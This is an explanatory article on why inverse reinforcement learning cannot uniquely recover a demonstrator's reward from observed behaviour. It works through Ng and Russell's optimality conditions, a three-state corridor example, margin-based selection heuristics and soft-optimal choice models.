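# Reward unidentifiability in inverse reinforcement learning, and effects that always accompany a goal

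## Inferring a goal from behaviour: the terms and the problem

Inverse reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that studies how to work out what an agent wants from what it does. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes down a reward, a number that scores each thing that can happen, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. In the inverse problem, the behaviour is given and the algorithm has to infer the reward.

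A person pays one coin at a machine that delivers a cup of coffee and always makes a noise as it does so. An observer who sees only this cannot tell whether the person wants the coffee, the noise or both. Most people would infer that the person wants the coffee from what they already know about people and coffee, not from the behaviour itself. A sound engineer collecting recordings of old vending machines would also pay the coin and leave with a cup of coffee.

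The person in this example is the demonstrator, and the observer, who may be an algorithm, is the learner. An accompanying effect is one that occurs whenever the demonstrator reaches the goal, at least in the behaviour or options under consideration. The noise is an accompanying effect if the goal is coffee, and the coffee is one if the goal is the noise. The observed behaviour is the same in both cases.

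### Environment, policy, reward and value

Researchers usually describe the demonstrator's situation as a Markov decision process, a model of step-by-step choice under uncertainty. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives a standard version with finitely many states and actions. Everything in the model except the reward belongs to the environment. This includes the states (the situations that can arise), the actions (the things the agent can do), and the transition probabilities. The transition probability P(s′ | s, a) is the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′. It depends only on the current state and action, not on anything earlier.

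The coffee machine example has three states: standing at the machine with a coin, having left with a cup after hearing the noise, and having left with the coin. The actions are paying and walking away. Paying always leads to the cup and the noise, and no state contains one without the other.

A policy is a rule for behaving. It gives, for every state, the probability π(a | s) that the agent takes action a there. A reward function R(s, a, s′) attaches a number to each transition from one state to the next. The agent does not pursue the next reward alone; it pursues a sum over time, in which later rewards count for less:

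R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + γR(s₁, a₁, s₂) + γ²R(s₂, a₂, s₃) + …

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, is also part of the environment. A reward that arrives one step later counts γ times as much, so an agent with a small γ is impatient.

Two further quantities do most of the work in the theory. The value function V gives the discounted sum that an agent can expect from a state onwards if it follows policy π:

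V^π(s) = E[ R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + γR(s₁, a₁, s₂) + γ²R(s₂, a₂, s₃) + … ], starting from s₀ = s

The action value Q gives the expected sum if the agent first takes a particular action and follows the policy afterwards:

Q^π(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) [ R(s, a, s′) + γV^π(s′) ], summing over all next states s′

In every state, an optimal policy takes only actions with the highest Q. We can drop the superscript for such a policy, and V(s) is the largest Q(s, a) among the actions available in s.

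If the person is a perfect optimiser, the purchase shows only that Q(at the machine, pay) is at least as large as Q(at the machine, walk away). The left side of this inequality combines the lost coin, the coffee, the noise and everything that follows from them, so someone who enjoys the coffee on the spot and someone who enjoys it an hour later at a desk may both satisfy it. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) regard separating immediate rewards from future ones as the fundamental challenge of the field, because a choice depends on their sum.

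Many authors write the reward as R(s, a), a function of state and action only, by averaging over possible next states. Skalse and Abate point out that the averaged reward is equivalent to the original only under the transition probabilities used in the averaging. For example, while a coffee machine works, any given policy scores the same under a reward for paying as under a reward for receiving coffee. Once the machine breaks, only a person with the first reward still has a reason to put coins in it.

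In practice learners seldom look for a separate number for every transition. They describe outcomes by features, which are measurable properties such as "coffee obtained", "noise made" or "coin spent", and assume that the reward is a weighted sum of them:

R(s, a, s′) = w₁φ₁(s, a, s′) + w₂φ₂(s, a, s′) + … + wₖφₖ(s, a, s′)

Here each φ measures one feature and each w is the weight that the demonstrator places on it, so the learner only has to find the weights. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, built their method on known features of this kind. Cao and colleagues hold that features help when fitting a model but do not significantly change the problem. However, features can hide the problem. If the learner's list of features leaves out the noise, the learner will attribute the purchase to the coffee because of the list, not because of anything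 the demonstrator did.

### The inverse problem and where it came from

The inverse problem is then to find the reward function that the demonstrator is pursuing, given the policy and (usually) the environment. The learner also needs a behavioural model, which is an assumption about how rewards produce behaviour. The simplest assumption is that the demonstrator acts optimally. Because people make mistakes and have limited information, many algorithms assume instead that the demonstrator is soft-optimal, choosing better actions more often but not always. Without a behavioural model, a purchase is not evidence of what a person likes, since people might buy things they dislike. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people choose routes and activities, makes the more general point that choices reveal payoffs only relative to the dynamics of the environment,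 the chooser's options and information, and an assumption about random variation in choice.

The question is older than machine learning. Bellman and Kalaba (1963), in *An Inverse Problem in Dynamic Programming and Automatic Control*, a memorandum for the RAND Corporation, asked which "criterion function or functions" lead to a policy, given that the policy is optimal and given the constraints on it. They solved some simple cases. A year later, the control theorist Rudolf Kalman gave the question its classic form. Engineers normally choose a cost function and derive a control law from it, which is a rule for steering a system based on measurements. Kalman took the control law as given and asked for all the cost functions that would make it optimal.

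Kalman gave a complete analysis for linear systems with a single control variable and quadratic costs, which grow with the square of the quantities they penalise. His central result is that a stable control law is optimal for some cost of this type if and only if its return difference, a standard engineering measure of the effect of feedback, has an absolute value of at least one at every frequency. Some control laws fail this test, so no cost in this family explains the behaviour they produce. When the family is wide enough, the problem is instead that too many costs fit the same behaviour.

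Economists met a similar problem in studying consumer choice. Paul Samuelson began the study of revealed preference in 1938, on the principle that what a consumer buys, when other things were affordable, is evidence of what the consumer prefers. In 1967 Sydney Afriat showed exactly when a finite record of prices and purchases is consistent with maximising some utility function, the economist's counterpart of a reward. Roughly, the purchases must never reveal a preference for one bundle over a second and also, directly or through a chain of other choices, for the second over the first. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) applies the same approach to machines, including radars that adapt to their targets. The method first tests whether the data fit utility maximisation, then estimates the full set of utilities that would explain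 them. Economists also studied the dynamic version of the problem, in which today's choice affects tomorrow's options. Cao and colleagues cite Thomas Sargent's 1978 work, which drew on observed changes in the demand for labour.

Stuart Russell brought the question into machine learning in 1998 and gave it its present name. According to *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018), one of his reasons was that computational models of human and animal behaviour are difficult to specify by hand. For example, a scientist cannot directly observe how an animal weighs speed against safety, and has to infer the weights from what the animal does. Russell already observed that the problem is ill-posed, meaning that the data do not determine the answer.

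Two years later, Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, produced the first algorithms and a theorem describing every reward function under which a given policy is optimal. They used the term degeneracy for the difficulty that many reward functions can explain the same policy. The simplest example is a reward that gives the same number to everything. All behaviour is optimal under that reward, so one possible explanation of the purchase at the coffee machine is that the person cares about nothing. Ng and Russell proposed heuristics that choose, from the many candidates, a reward under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by as much as possible. These heuristics always select a reward, but they add no evidence that it is the demonstrator's own.

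### Too little data and the wrong kind of data

A learner can fail to find the reward because it has too little data. For example, it cannot tell a daily habit from a whim after observing a single purchase. It can also fail because several rewards explain the behaviour equally well, however much data it has. Identifiability concerns only this second problem. A reward is identifiable if unlimited data of a given kind, under stated assumptions, determine it uniquely. It is partially identifiable if such data rule out some candidates but leave more than one.

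Cao and colleagues keep the two difficulties apart by splitting the learner's work into two stages. In the first, the learner estimates the policy by counting:

estimate of π(a | s) = (number of times the demonstrator took a in s) / (number of times the demonstrator was in s)

As the observations accumulate, this fraction converges on the true probability, provided that the demonstrator keeps returning to every state. The learner can estimate the transition probabilities in the same way if the demonstrator also tries every action often enough. A perfect optimiser may never try some actions, in which case the learner must get the transition probabilities from another source. All the statistical uncertainty arises in this first stage, and it vanishes as the data grow. In the second stage, the learner knows the policy perfectly and has to infer the reward from it. Cao and colleagues prove that,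 for a soft-optimal demonstrator in a single environment, perfect knowledge of the policy does not determine the reward. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) likewise states that, for rewards that depend on state and action, the ambiguity remains "regardless of how rich the data is".

Suppose the observer returns to the coffee machine every morning for ten years and sees the same person pay every time. The observer can now be nearly certain of the person's policy and will know exactly what the habit costs. But the last morning adds nothing to what the first showed about whether the person comes for the coffee or for the noise.

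The definition needs the qualifications "of a given kind" and "under stated assumptions" because the same reward may be identifiable in one set-up and not in another. *Inverse stochastic optimal controls* (2020), which studies systems that evolve continuously under random disturbances, obtains a unique answer after adding conditions on the system and on the family of costs. In consumer theory, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* cites a 1978 result that if utility cannot change faster than some fixed rate as the bundle of goods changes, an ever-growing record of choices eventually yields a single preference ordering. Consumers in that theory face changing prices and choose among many bundles. The coffee buyer faces one machine with one bundle, and observing more identical mornings does not make up for that lack of variety.

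### Imitating, predicting and understanding

How much the ambiguity matters depends on how the learned reward will be used. The least demanding use is imitation, where a machine only has to do what the demonstrator does in the same surroundings. A robot rewarded only for noise will still pay the coin and come back with the coffee, which is enough for imitation. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm is guaranteed to produce a policy that does nearly as well as the expert, measured by the expert's own unknown reward, even though it may never recover that reward. This works because, if the reward is a weighted sum of features, two policies with the same expected discounted total of every feature have the same value, whatever the weights are. The learner can therefore match the expert's totals of coffee, noise and coins spent without knowing which of them the expert cares about.

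A learner could copy the policy directly, but Ng and Russell argued for inferring the reward because it is often "a much more parsimonious description of behavior" (quoted in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, 2026, a survey of the field and its counterpart in econometrics). A few reward weights can describe behaviour across thousands of states.

More importantly, a policy is specific to the environment in which the demonstrator formed it. Arora and Doshi note that even a slight change, such as more noise in the transitions, can make a learned policy unusable, while the reward can carry over. The reward can therefore serve the second use, predicting what the demonstrator will do in new conditions. In economics, Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that people's decision rules respond to their circumstances, so a model fitted to the old rules fails when a government changes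 its policy. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the example of a Tobin tax, a levy on financial transactions. A record of how investors trade without the tax is not enough to forecast its effect, which depends on how much they want to trade.

Choosing the wrong candidate reward matters more for prediction than for imitation, because it may lead to a wrong forecast. A learner who concluded that the coffee buyer wanted the machine's noise rather than the coffee would expect the buyer to walk past a silent machine.

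Understanding the demonstrator is more demanding still, because the learned reward has to be right about what the demonstrator wants, and successful prediction is only evidence that it is. Two rewards may make the same predictions in every environment the learner examines and still attribute different wants to the person. A reward can also predict well because it reflects something other than what the person wants, such as a mistaken belief. Someone who thinks the coffee machine is a tea machine will reliably buy coffee from it until they find out, so a reward for coffee would predict their behaviour even though they want tea. Biologists who use the method to study animals need this kind of understanding, as does anyone who hopes to learn a person's preferences in order to act on them. Skalse and Abate wrote their analysis mainly for this purpose. They remark that observed behaviour can have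 several explanations because there can be several reasons for doing the same thing.

Even the correct reward function may leave out part of what people mean when they ask why someone did something. An intended effect is one the agent acts to bring about, as an end or as a means, while a foreseen side effect is one the agent expects but does not act to bring about. Theories of intention disagree about how to draw this distinction in hard cases, but the regular customer at the coffee machine is an easy case. She expects the noise and may even like it, in which case her true reward function gives it a positive weight, but she still goes there for the coffee.

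## The rewards under which an observed policy is optimal

The purchase at the coffee machine gave the learner one inequality, that paying must be worth at least as much as walking away. A complete policy gives one such inequality for each action the demonstrator could have taken but did not, in every state. Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* combines these inequalities into a single condition on the reward. The condition assumes that the demonstrator is perfectly optimal and that the learner knows the policy and the environment exactly, so any remaining ambiguity is not caused by the demonstrator's mistakes or by missing data.

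### From the Bellman equation to a test for rewards

The theorem concerns rewards that depend only on the state. The agent collects R(s) for each step it spends in state s, so with n states the reward function is a vector R of n numbers. Each action a has a transition matrix P_a, whose entry in row s and column s′ is the probability that taking a in s leads to s′. The policy's transition matrix P_π takes its row for each state from the matrix of the action that the policy picks there.

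Under π, the value of a state is the reward in that state plus the discounted value of wherever the policy leads next. This is the Bellman equation, and for all states at once it reads:

V = R + γP_πV

Moving the last term to the left gives (I − γP_π)V = R, where I is the identity matrix. The matrix in brackets always has an inverse when γ is below 1, so:

V = (I − γP_π)⁻¹R

For rewards that depend only on the state, the action value is

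Q(s, a) = R(s) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

The policy is optimal exactly when no single departure from it raises the value in any state. If one did, the agent could do better than π. If none does, V solves the equation that defines the best achievable values, and that equation has only one solution. The term R(s) is the same for every action and drops out of the comparison, a step that Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides, writes out in full. The positive factor γ drops out too. What remains is P_πV ≥ P_aV, which must hold in every state. Substituting the formula for V gives the theorem:

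(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every action a

Amin and Singh (2016) use this form in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Ng and Russell relabelled the actions so that the policy takes action a₁ in every state, which is equivalent.

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. Komanduru and Honorio (2019), in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, expand the middle factor as a sum:

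(I − γP_π)⁻¹ = I + γP_π + γ²P_π² + γ³P_π³ + …

Each power of P_π gives the probabilities of being in each state after that many steps. The sum therefore gives the expected number of visits to each state, with later visits weighted less, and multiplying it by R gives the value of each starting state. The left factor, P_π − P_a, is the difference between the next-state probabilities under the policy's action and under a. The whole product is the policy's advantage over a in the expected value of the next state, and the theorem requires that this advantage is never negative.

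### The shape of the solution set

With n states and k actions there are n(k − 1) inequalities, each requiring a weighted sum of the n unknown rewards to be at least zero. Each inequality restricts the reward vector R to one side of a flat boundary through the origin, and the solutions are the vectors that satisfy all of these restrictions. R = 0 is always a solution, because it turns every inequality into 0 ≥ 0.

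The region is also convex, meaning that if R and R′ both pass the test, so does every weighted average wR + (1 − w)R′ with w between 0 and 1. This is because a weighted average of two non-negative numbers is non-negative. For example, if a reward for coffee and a reward for noise both explain the purchase, so does every weighted average of them. Amin and Singh also set a lowest and a highest allowed reward, which makes the region a polytope, the many-dimensional counterpart of a polygon.

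The theorem still rules out some rewards. Suppose someone paces between two rooms, switching at every step although they could stay in either. This is optimal only if each room is worth at least as much as the other. The two rooms must therefore have equal value, which is possible only if their rewards are also equal.

This causes trouble in practice, because animals and people often pursue several goals in turn. Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization*, warn that fitting one reward to a record of such behavior is likely to give zero for every state. They instead split the record into segments, each with its own subgoal, and fit a separate reward to each.

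The solution set is larger still when rewards may depend on the action as well as the state. Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use an explicit recipe for tasks with a fixed number of steps. Its discounted version is:

R(s, a) = V(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) − c(s, a)

The value V(s) of each state can be any number. The penalty c(s, a) is zero for actions that the demonstrator takes and can be any non-negative number for the others. A reward makes the observed policy optimal if and only if it has this form. State-only rewards leave less freedom, because the reward must be the same for every action in a state, but they still leave a good deal.

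### A corridor with three states

A small example shows how much. A corridor has three states in a row: start, middle and end. The agent can move left or right, and a wall at each side stops it from leaving, so moving right at the end means staying there. The demonstrator always moves right. The discount factor is 0.9, and the rewards are 0 at the start, r in the middle and 1 at the end. Working backwards from the end, the values under this policy are:

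V(end) = 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10

V(middle) = r + 0.9 × 10 = r + 9

V(start) = 0 + 0.9 × (r + 9) = 0.9r + 8.1

The theorem compares the state that the policy leads to with the state that moving left leads to:

- At the start, moving right leads to the middle and moving left leaves the agent where it is. This requires r + 9 ≥ 0.9r + 8.1, so r ≥ −9.
- In the middle, moving right leads to the end and moving left to the start. This requires 10 ≥ 0.9r + 8.1, so r can be at most about 2.1.
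- At the end, moving right means staying and moving left leads to the middle. This requires 10 ≥ r + 9, so r ≤ 1.

The policy is therefore optimal for every r from −9 to 1. With r = 0.5, the middle state is rewarding in itself. With r = −5, one step in the middle cancels the reward from five steps at the end, and the agent goes through only because there is no other route. In both cases the agent walks right and stays at the end, so a learner who watches it forever cannot tell whether the middle state's reward is positive or strongly negative.

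The upper limit is 1 because with any higher reward the middle would be better than the end, and the agent would step back into it. The lower limit depends on the agent's patience. The end gives a reward of 1 at every step for ever, which is worth 10 on arrival and 9 one step earlier, so the agent will accept a single reward as low as −9 to get there. For a general discount factor γ, the lower limit is −γ/(1 − γ), which is −1 for γ = 0.5 and −99 for γ = 0.99. The same behaviour is therefore compatible with a lower reward in the middle when the demonstrator cares more about the future.

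### Differences of unit and differences of motive

Some of the ambiguity comes only from how one writes the reward down. To separate this part from the rest, Amin and Singh call two rewards behaviourally equivalent if they have the same optimal policies in every environment with the same states, whatever the actions, transition probabilities and discount factor.

Adding the same number to the reward of every state gives an equivalent reward. Each value rises by that number divided by 1 − γ, so no comparison between states changes. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number also changes nothing, since it stretches every difference in value by the same factor. In Amin and Singh's example, an agent with rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states has the same incentives as one with 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. They therefore put every reward into a standard form by subtracting the lowest value and dividing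 by the range, and they prove that two rewards are equivalent if and only if their standard forms agree. (Shifts are harmless here because the process never stops. If the agent could end it, a bonus for every step would matter, as it does to a worker who is paid by the hour and decides when to go home.)

Constant rewards need separate treatment because they fit any behaviour in every environment without being equivalent to a real preference. Excluding R = 0 does not help much. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, require the rewards to be non-negative and to add up to one. This rules out R = 0 but still allows a constant reward that spreads the total evenly over all states and actions.

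Amin and Singh use the term representational unidentifiability for both the constant rewards that fit all behaviour and the shifts and rescalings that no behaviour can reveal. They regard it as unavoidable but superficial, and they adjust the definition of success to allow for it. An algorithm succeeds at identification if it returns a reward equivalent to the true one whenever the true reward is not constant. If the true reward is constant, the algorithm may return anything. This exemption is needed because an indifferent agent may happen to act exactly like an agent with a goal, so an algorithm guaranteed to recognise indifference would have to misjudge the agent with the goal.

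The remaining kind, experimental unidentifiability, arises when rewards that are not equivalent, and would lead to different behaviour somewhere, are all consistent with the behaviour that the learner has observed. All the uncertainty about r in the corridor is of this kind. Setting the start to 0 and the end to 1 already removes the freedom to shift and rescale, and the learner can bring any non-constant solution into this form. If someone built a second passage of the same length, through a neutral state, an agent with r = −5 would take it and an agent with r = 0.5 would not.

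Amin and Singh illustrate the same thing with a grid of squares and some walls. From every square, the agent takes a shortest path to a square marked x and stays there. One explanation is that x has a large reward and all other squares have none. Another is that a square marked y, which lies on a shortest path to x, also has a smaller reward, so the agent goes through y whenever that doesn't lengthen the path. The observed policy is optimal under both rewards, because if only x has a reward, all shortest paths to x are equally good, including those through y.

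In the grid, if the agent has a choice of equally short routes and takes the one through y, the learner can at least conclude that the agent does not dislike y compared with the squares on the other routes. The learner cannot conclude this in the corridor, which has only one route. To settle such cases, Amin and Singh propose observing the agent in other environments.

### Choosing one reward from many

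Most algorithms have to return a single reward, so they need a rule for choosing one. To apply their heuristics, Ng and Russell take the policy's advantage over the best of the other actions in each state, which is the margin in that state, and add the margins up. From this sum they subtract a penalty for the size of the rewards. As Komanduru and Honorio set it out, the problem is:

maximise Σ (margin in state s) − λ Σ |R(s)|, summing over all states s

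subject to the theorem's inequalities and to |R(s)| ≤ R_max

The upper limit R_max is necessary because doubling all the rewards doubles all the margins, so without a limit there would be no best answer. The researcher chooses λ, the weight of the penalty, and higher values favour rewards that are zero in most states. The problem is a linear program (it maximises a linear expression under linear constraints), so standard software solves it quickly even with many states.

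The corridor is small enough to solve by hand. If the rewards of the start, middle and end are R₁, R₂ and R₃, the margins are:

start: −R₁ + 0.1R₂ + 0.9R₃

middle: −R₁ − 0.9R₂ + 1.9R₃

end: −R₂ + R₃

They add up to −2R₁ − 1.8R₂ + 3.8R₃. With R_max = 1, the answer depends on λ as follows. The last column shifts and rescales each answer so that the start has reward 0 and the end has reward 1, as before.

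| Penalty λ | Chosen rewards (start, middle, end) | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
| below 1.8 | −1, −1, 1 | 0 |
| between 1.8 and 2 | −1, 0, 1 | 0.5 |
| between 2 and 3.8 | 0, 0, 1 | 0 |
| above 3.8 | 0, 0, 0 | none, since the reward is constant |

The demonstrator does the same thing in every row. Depending on a setting that the researcher picked, the inferred reward implies that the agent is as indifferent to the middle as to the start, that it likes the middle half as much as the end, or that it cares about nothing. Zhu and colleagues prove that the program always returns zero when λ is above some critical value, as in the last row. They suggest setting λ just below that value to obtain the simplest nonzero reward. No setting in the table gives a negative r, although nine tenths of the range that fits the behaviour is negative.

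Komanduru and Honorio use a different rule and get a different answer. They require every margin to be at least 1 and then minimize the total size of the rewards. In the corridor this gives −0.1, 0 and 1, which corresponds to an r of about 0.09. They also prove that when the learner has to estimate the transition probabilities, the chosen reward very probably makes the observed policy optimal in the real environment, provided that the learner has enough observations and some reward makes the policy strictly better than its alternatives. This guarantees only that the chosen reward belongs to the solution set. The number of observations needed grows roughly with the square of the number of states.

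A perfectly optimal demonstrator takes the better action however small its advantage, so its choices contain no information about the size of the margins. In the corridor, an agent with r = −8.9 is close to indifferent about setting out from the start, but it sets out just as reliably as an agent with r = 0. This undercuts the intuitive argument for large margins, which is that a reward explains the demonstrator's behaviour if it makes the policy far better than the alternatives, but leaves the choice looking accidental if the alternatives are nearly as good. Amin and Singh describe the idea in similar terms, as a search for the strongest explanation of the behaviour. Under perfect optimality, a preference for large margins needs a different justification.

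The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, an introduction to Ng and Russell's work, notes that they did not regard their criteria as the only possible ones. The criteria can work well when the true reward happens to suit them. Zhu and colleagues tested the linear program on a 16 by 16 grid where each move had a 10% chance of going in a random direction. The recovered reward had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the true one, on a scale where proportional rewards score 1 and a random guess should score around 0. The best policy under the recovered reward agreed with the original in 94% of the squares. The program's constraints already force the original policy to be optimal under the recovered reward, so the remaining 6% should be ties or rounding errors. The similarity score is more informative about the method, but Zhu and colleagues could calculate it only because they had written the true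 reward themselves. A learner studying a real demonstrator does not know the true reward and so cannot make this comparison.

Some researchers, such as Metelli and colleagues, therefore estimate the whole set of rewards that fit, known as the feasible reward set, and leave the selection of a single reward for later. In the corridor, they would report the range from −9 to 1 rather than a single number. Reporting the whole set is more honest if the learner knows only that the demonstrator is optimal, because every reward in the set is then an equally plausible candidate (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2025, *Reward Compatibility*). It is less useful to someone who has to program a robot, and Kim and colleagues point out that a solver asked for any member of the set may return a constant reward.

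Lazzati and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, a learner cannot efficiently estimate the feasible set when the number of states is very large. They replace the yes-or-no test with a measure of how far the demonstrator's policy falls short of the best policy under each candidate reward. In the corridor, r = 1.1 fails Ng and Russell's test because the agent ought to keep stepping back into the middle. But an agent that starts at the beginning and stays at the end once it arrives loses only about 4% of the achievable value, and a person might well not notice the loss.

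## What imperfect choices reveal about the reward

People sometimes take the worse of two actions, and they usually do so more often when the difference in reward is small. How often they make a mistake is therefore evidence of how much reward they lose by making it. A perfect optimiser provides no such evidence because it never makes mistakes.

Suppose one customer buys coffee from the machine on 73 mornings out of 100, and another on 99 out of 100. A learner that allows for imperfect choices can infer that both customers prefer to buy, and that the second has more to gain from it. If it assumed perfect optimality, it would have to conclude, less plausibly, that both are exactly indifferent, because a perfect optimiser mixes two actions only when they are equally good.

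Putting a number on the gain requires a model of how value affects frequency. The usual choice is the soft-optimal policy:

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)/τ) / Σ exp(Q(s, b)/τ), summing over all actions b

The temperature τ is a positive number that controls how random the choices are. At a high temperature the demonstrator takes all actions almost equally often, and as τ approaches zero it becomes a perfect optimiser. At any temperature in between, every action has some chance of occurring. Comparing two actions in the same state and taking logarithms gives

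Q(s, a) − Q(s, b) = τ [log π(a | s) − log π(b | s)]

The first customer pays 73 times for every 27 times they walk away, and log(73/27) is about 1, so paying is worth about 1τ more to them than walking away. For the second customer, log(99/1) is about 4.6, so the difference is about 4.6τ.

These differences come in units of τ, and behaviour does not reveal the size of τ. Someone who cares twice as much about coffee but chooses at twice the temperature buys it exactly as often. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) sets τ to 1, as is standard, and measures all rewards in those units.

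The measurement also depends on the type of mistake. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) show this in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* for people who compare pairs of behaviours and pick the better one. Perfect choices reveal only how a person ranks the options, but if the probability of a mistake falls exponentially as the difference in value grows, the choices also reveal how large that difference is. Many other kinds of noise do not have this property. A customer who pressed the wrong button one morning in ten, whatever was at stake, would buy coffee 90% of the time whether it was worth a little to them or a lot.

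### Two models of an imperfect demonstrator

Researchers use two versions of the soft-optimal policy, which define Q differently. In the Boltzmann-rational model, Q is the action value of a perfect optimiser. The demonstrator rates each action as if all its later choices will be perfect, but then chooses imperfectly again at the next step.

In the maximum-causal-entropy model, the demonstrator's ratings take its later randomness into account. This model comes from Brian Ziebart's 2010 doctoral thesis. It treats randomness as something the demonstrator gets a bonus for, measured by the entropy of its choices:

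H(π(· | s)) = −Σ π(a | s) log π(a | s)

Entropy is zero when the demonstrator always does the same thing and highest when all actions are equally likely. The demonstrator maximises the discounted sum of R(s, a) + τH(π(· | s)). The best policy for this purpose has the soft-optimal form, with

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

V(s) = τ log Σ exp(Q(s, a)/τ)

The soft value V(s) replaces the largest Q(s, a), which would be the value for a perfect optimiser. V(s) is never smaller than the largest Q(s, a) and, with k actions, exceeds it by at most τ log k.

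Suppose two doors lead to two cafés. The first café serves one drink, the second serves two drinks that are each exactly as good as the first café's, and the visit ends after one drink. A Boltzmann-rational visitor takes each door half the time, because the best drinks in the two cafés are equally good. For a maximum-causal-entropy visitor, the second café is worth τ log 2 more because it offers a choice of drinks. With γ = 0.9, this visitor takes the second door about 65% of the time.

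A learner who observes the 65% therefore needs to know which model applies. All three drinks may be equally good under maximum causal entropy, but the second café must have a better drink under Boltzmann rationality.

### One reward for every value function

The soft-optimal formula takes a simple form in the maximum-causal-entropy model, because the logarithm of its denominator is V(s)/τ:

τ log π(a | s) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

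Writing out Q and rearranging gives the reward:

R(s, a) = τ log π(a | s) + V(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

A learner with unlimited data knows the policy. If it also knows the environment and the temperature, the only unknown on the right-hand side is V. The main theorem of Cao and colleagues shows that the policy does not determine V. For any policy that gives every action a positive probability, and any function v that assigns a number to each state, exactly one reward makes the policy soft-optimal with v as its value function. The formula gives this reward when v replaces V.

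There cannot be more than one such reward, because the formula follows from the definitions. To see that the formula always works, we have to check that an agent with this reward really has the value function v. Substituting the reward into the definition of the soft value gives

τ log Σ exp((τ log π(a | s) + v(s))/τ) = v(s) + τ log Σ π(a | s) = v(s)

The last step holds because the probabilities add up to 1. So v solves the equation for the soft value, and it is the only solution. If another solution were below v anywhere, there would be a state where it fell furthest below. The shortfall there would be at most γ times an average of the shortfalls one step later, none of which is larger. This is impossible for a positive shortfall, because γ is below 1. The same argument shows that the other solution never exceeds v.

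Metelli and colleagues' formula for a perfect optimiser left both the values V(s) and the penalties for avoided actions free. The new formula has the same structure, with −τ log π(a | s) as the penalty. The learner can therefore infer the size of each penalty from imperfect choices, but the values remain as free as before.

Counting the unknowns leads to the same conclusion. With 5 states and 3 actions, the reward consists of 15 numbers. The policy has 15 probabilities, but the three in each state add up to 1, so only two per state are independent, which makes 10 independent observations. This leaves 15 − 10 = 5 free numbers, one value v(s) for each state. In general, n states and k actions give nk unknowns and n(k − 1) observations, so n numbers are free however many actions there are.

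Part of this ambiguity is trivial, because raising v by the same amount c in every state just adds the constant (1 − γ)c to every reward. This accounts for one of the five free numbers in the example. The other four change the rewards of some actions or states relative to others.

The simplest choice is v = 0 everywhere, which makes the reward equal to τ log π(a | s). The more often the demonstrator takes an action, the higher its reward. For the customer who buys coffee on 73% of mornings, with τ = 1, the reward is −0.31 for paying and −1.31 for walking away. This reward explains the behaviour perfectly, but only by restating the customer's habits. Van der Laan and colleagues prove that it still gives the correct difference in value between any two policies in the same environment with the same discount factor.

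An agent with v = 0 has no reason to look ahead, because every state is worth the same to it. Cao and colleagues observe that many maximum-entropy algorithms tacitly assume the demonstrator is short-sighted in this way. These algorithms model the probability of an action as proportional to the exponential of its immediate reward, which amounts to choosing a constant v. The theorem shows that every choice of v, including this one, is consistent with any data.

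### The corridor with an imperfect walker

In the corridor from the previous section, always walking right was compatible with any reward r in the middle from −9 to 1. Mistakes tell the learner much more, provided that the reward depends only on the state. Consider two imperfect walkers, both soft-optimal in the maximum-causal-entropy sense, with γ = 0.9 as before:

| | Right at the start | Right in the middle | Right (staying) at the end | Implied r |
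|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker A | 75% | 90% | 75% | 0.23 |
| Walker B | 50% | 90% | 90% | −1.9 |

Both usually go right once they are in the middle, but B often hesitates at the start and A seldom does. The calculation for B goes as follows, with τ = 1 and the value of the start set to 0. At the start B goes left and right equally often, so the middle must be worth as much as the start, and V(middle) = 0. In the middle B goes right nine times as often as left, so 0.9 × V(end) = log 9, which gives V(end) = 2.44. The formula for the reward, applied to the action of moving left, then gives:

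R(start) = log 0.5 + 0 − 0.9 × 0 = −0.69

R(middle) = log 0.1 + 0 − 0.9 × 0 = −2.30

R(end) = log 0.1 + 2.44 − 0.9 × 0 = 0.14

If we shift and rescale these numbers so that the start has reward 0 and the end has reward 1, the middle has reward of about −1.9. B dislikes the middle but crosses it to get to the end. This result does not depend on the temperature τ, because changing τ multiplies all three rewards by the same factor.

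This works because a state-only reward must be the same for both actions. The formula usually gives different numbers for moving left and moving right, and they agree in all three states only if the learner chooses the right v, up to a constant. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) states that, in general, state-only rewards are identifiable up to a constant if and only if no non-constant function Φ makes Φ(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) Φ(s′) the same for every action in each state. The corridor meets this condition because moving left and moving right always lead to different states, and these differences link all three states.

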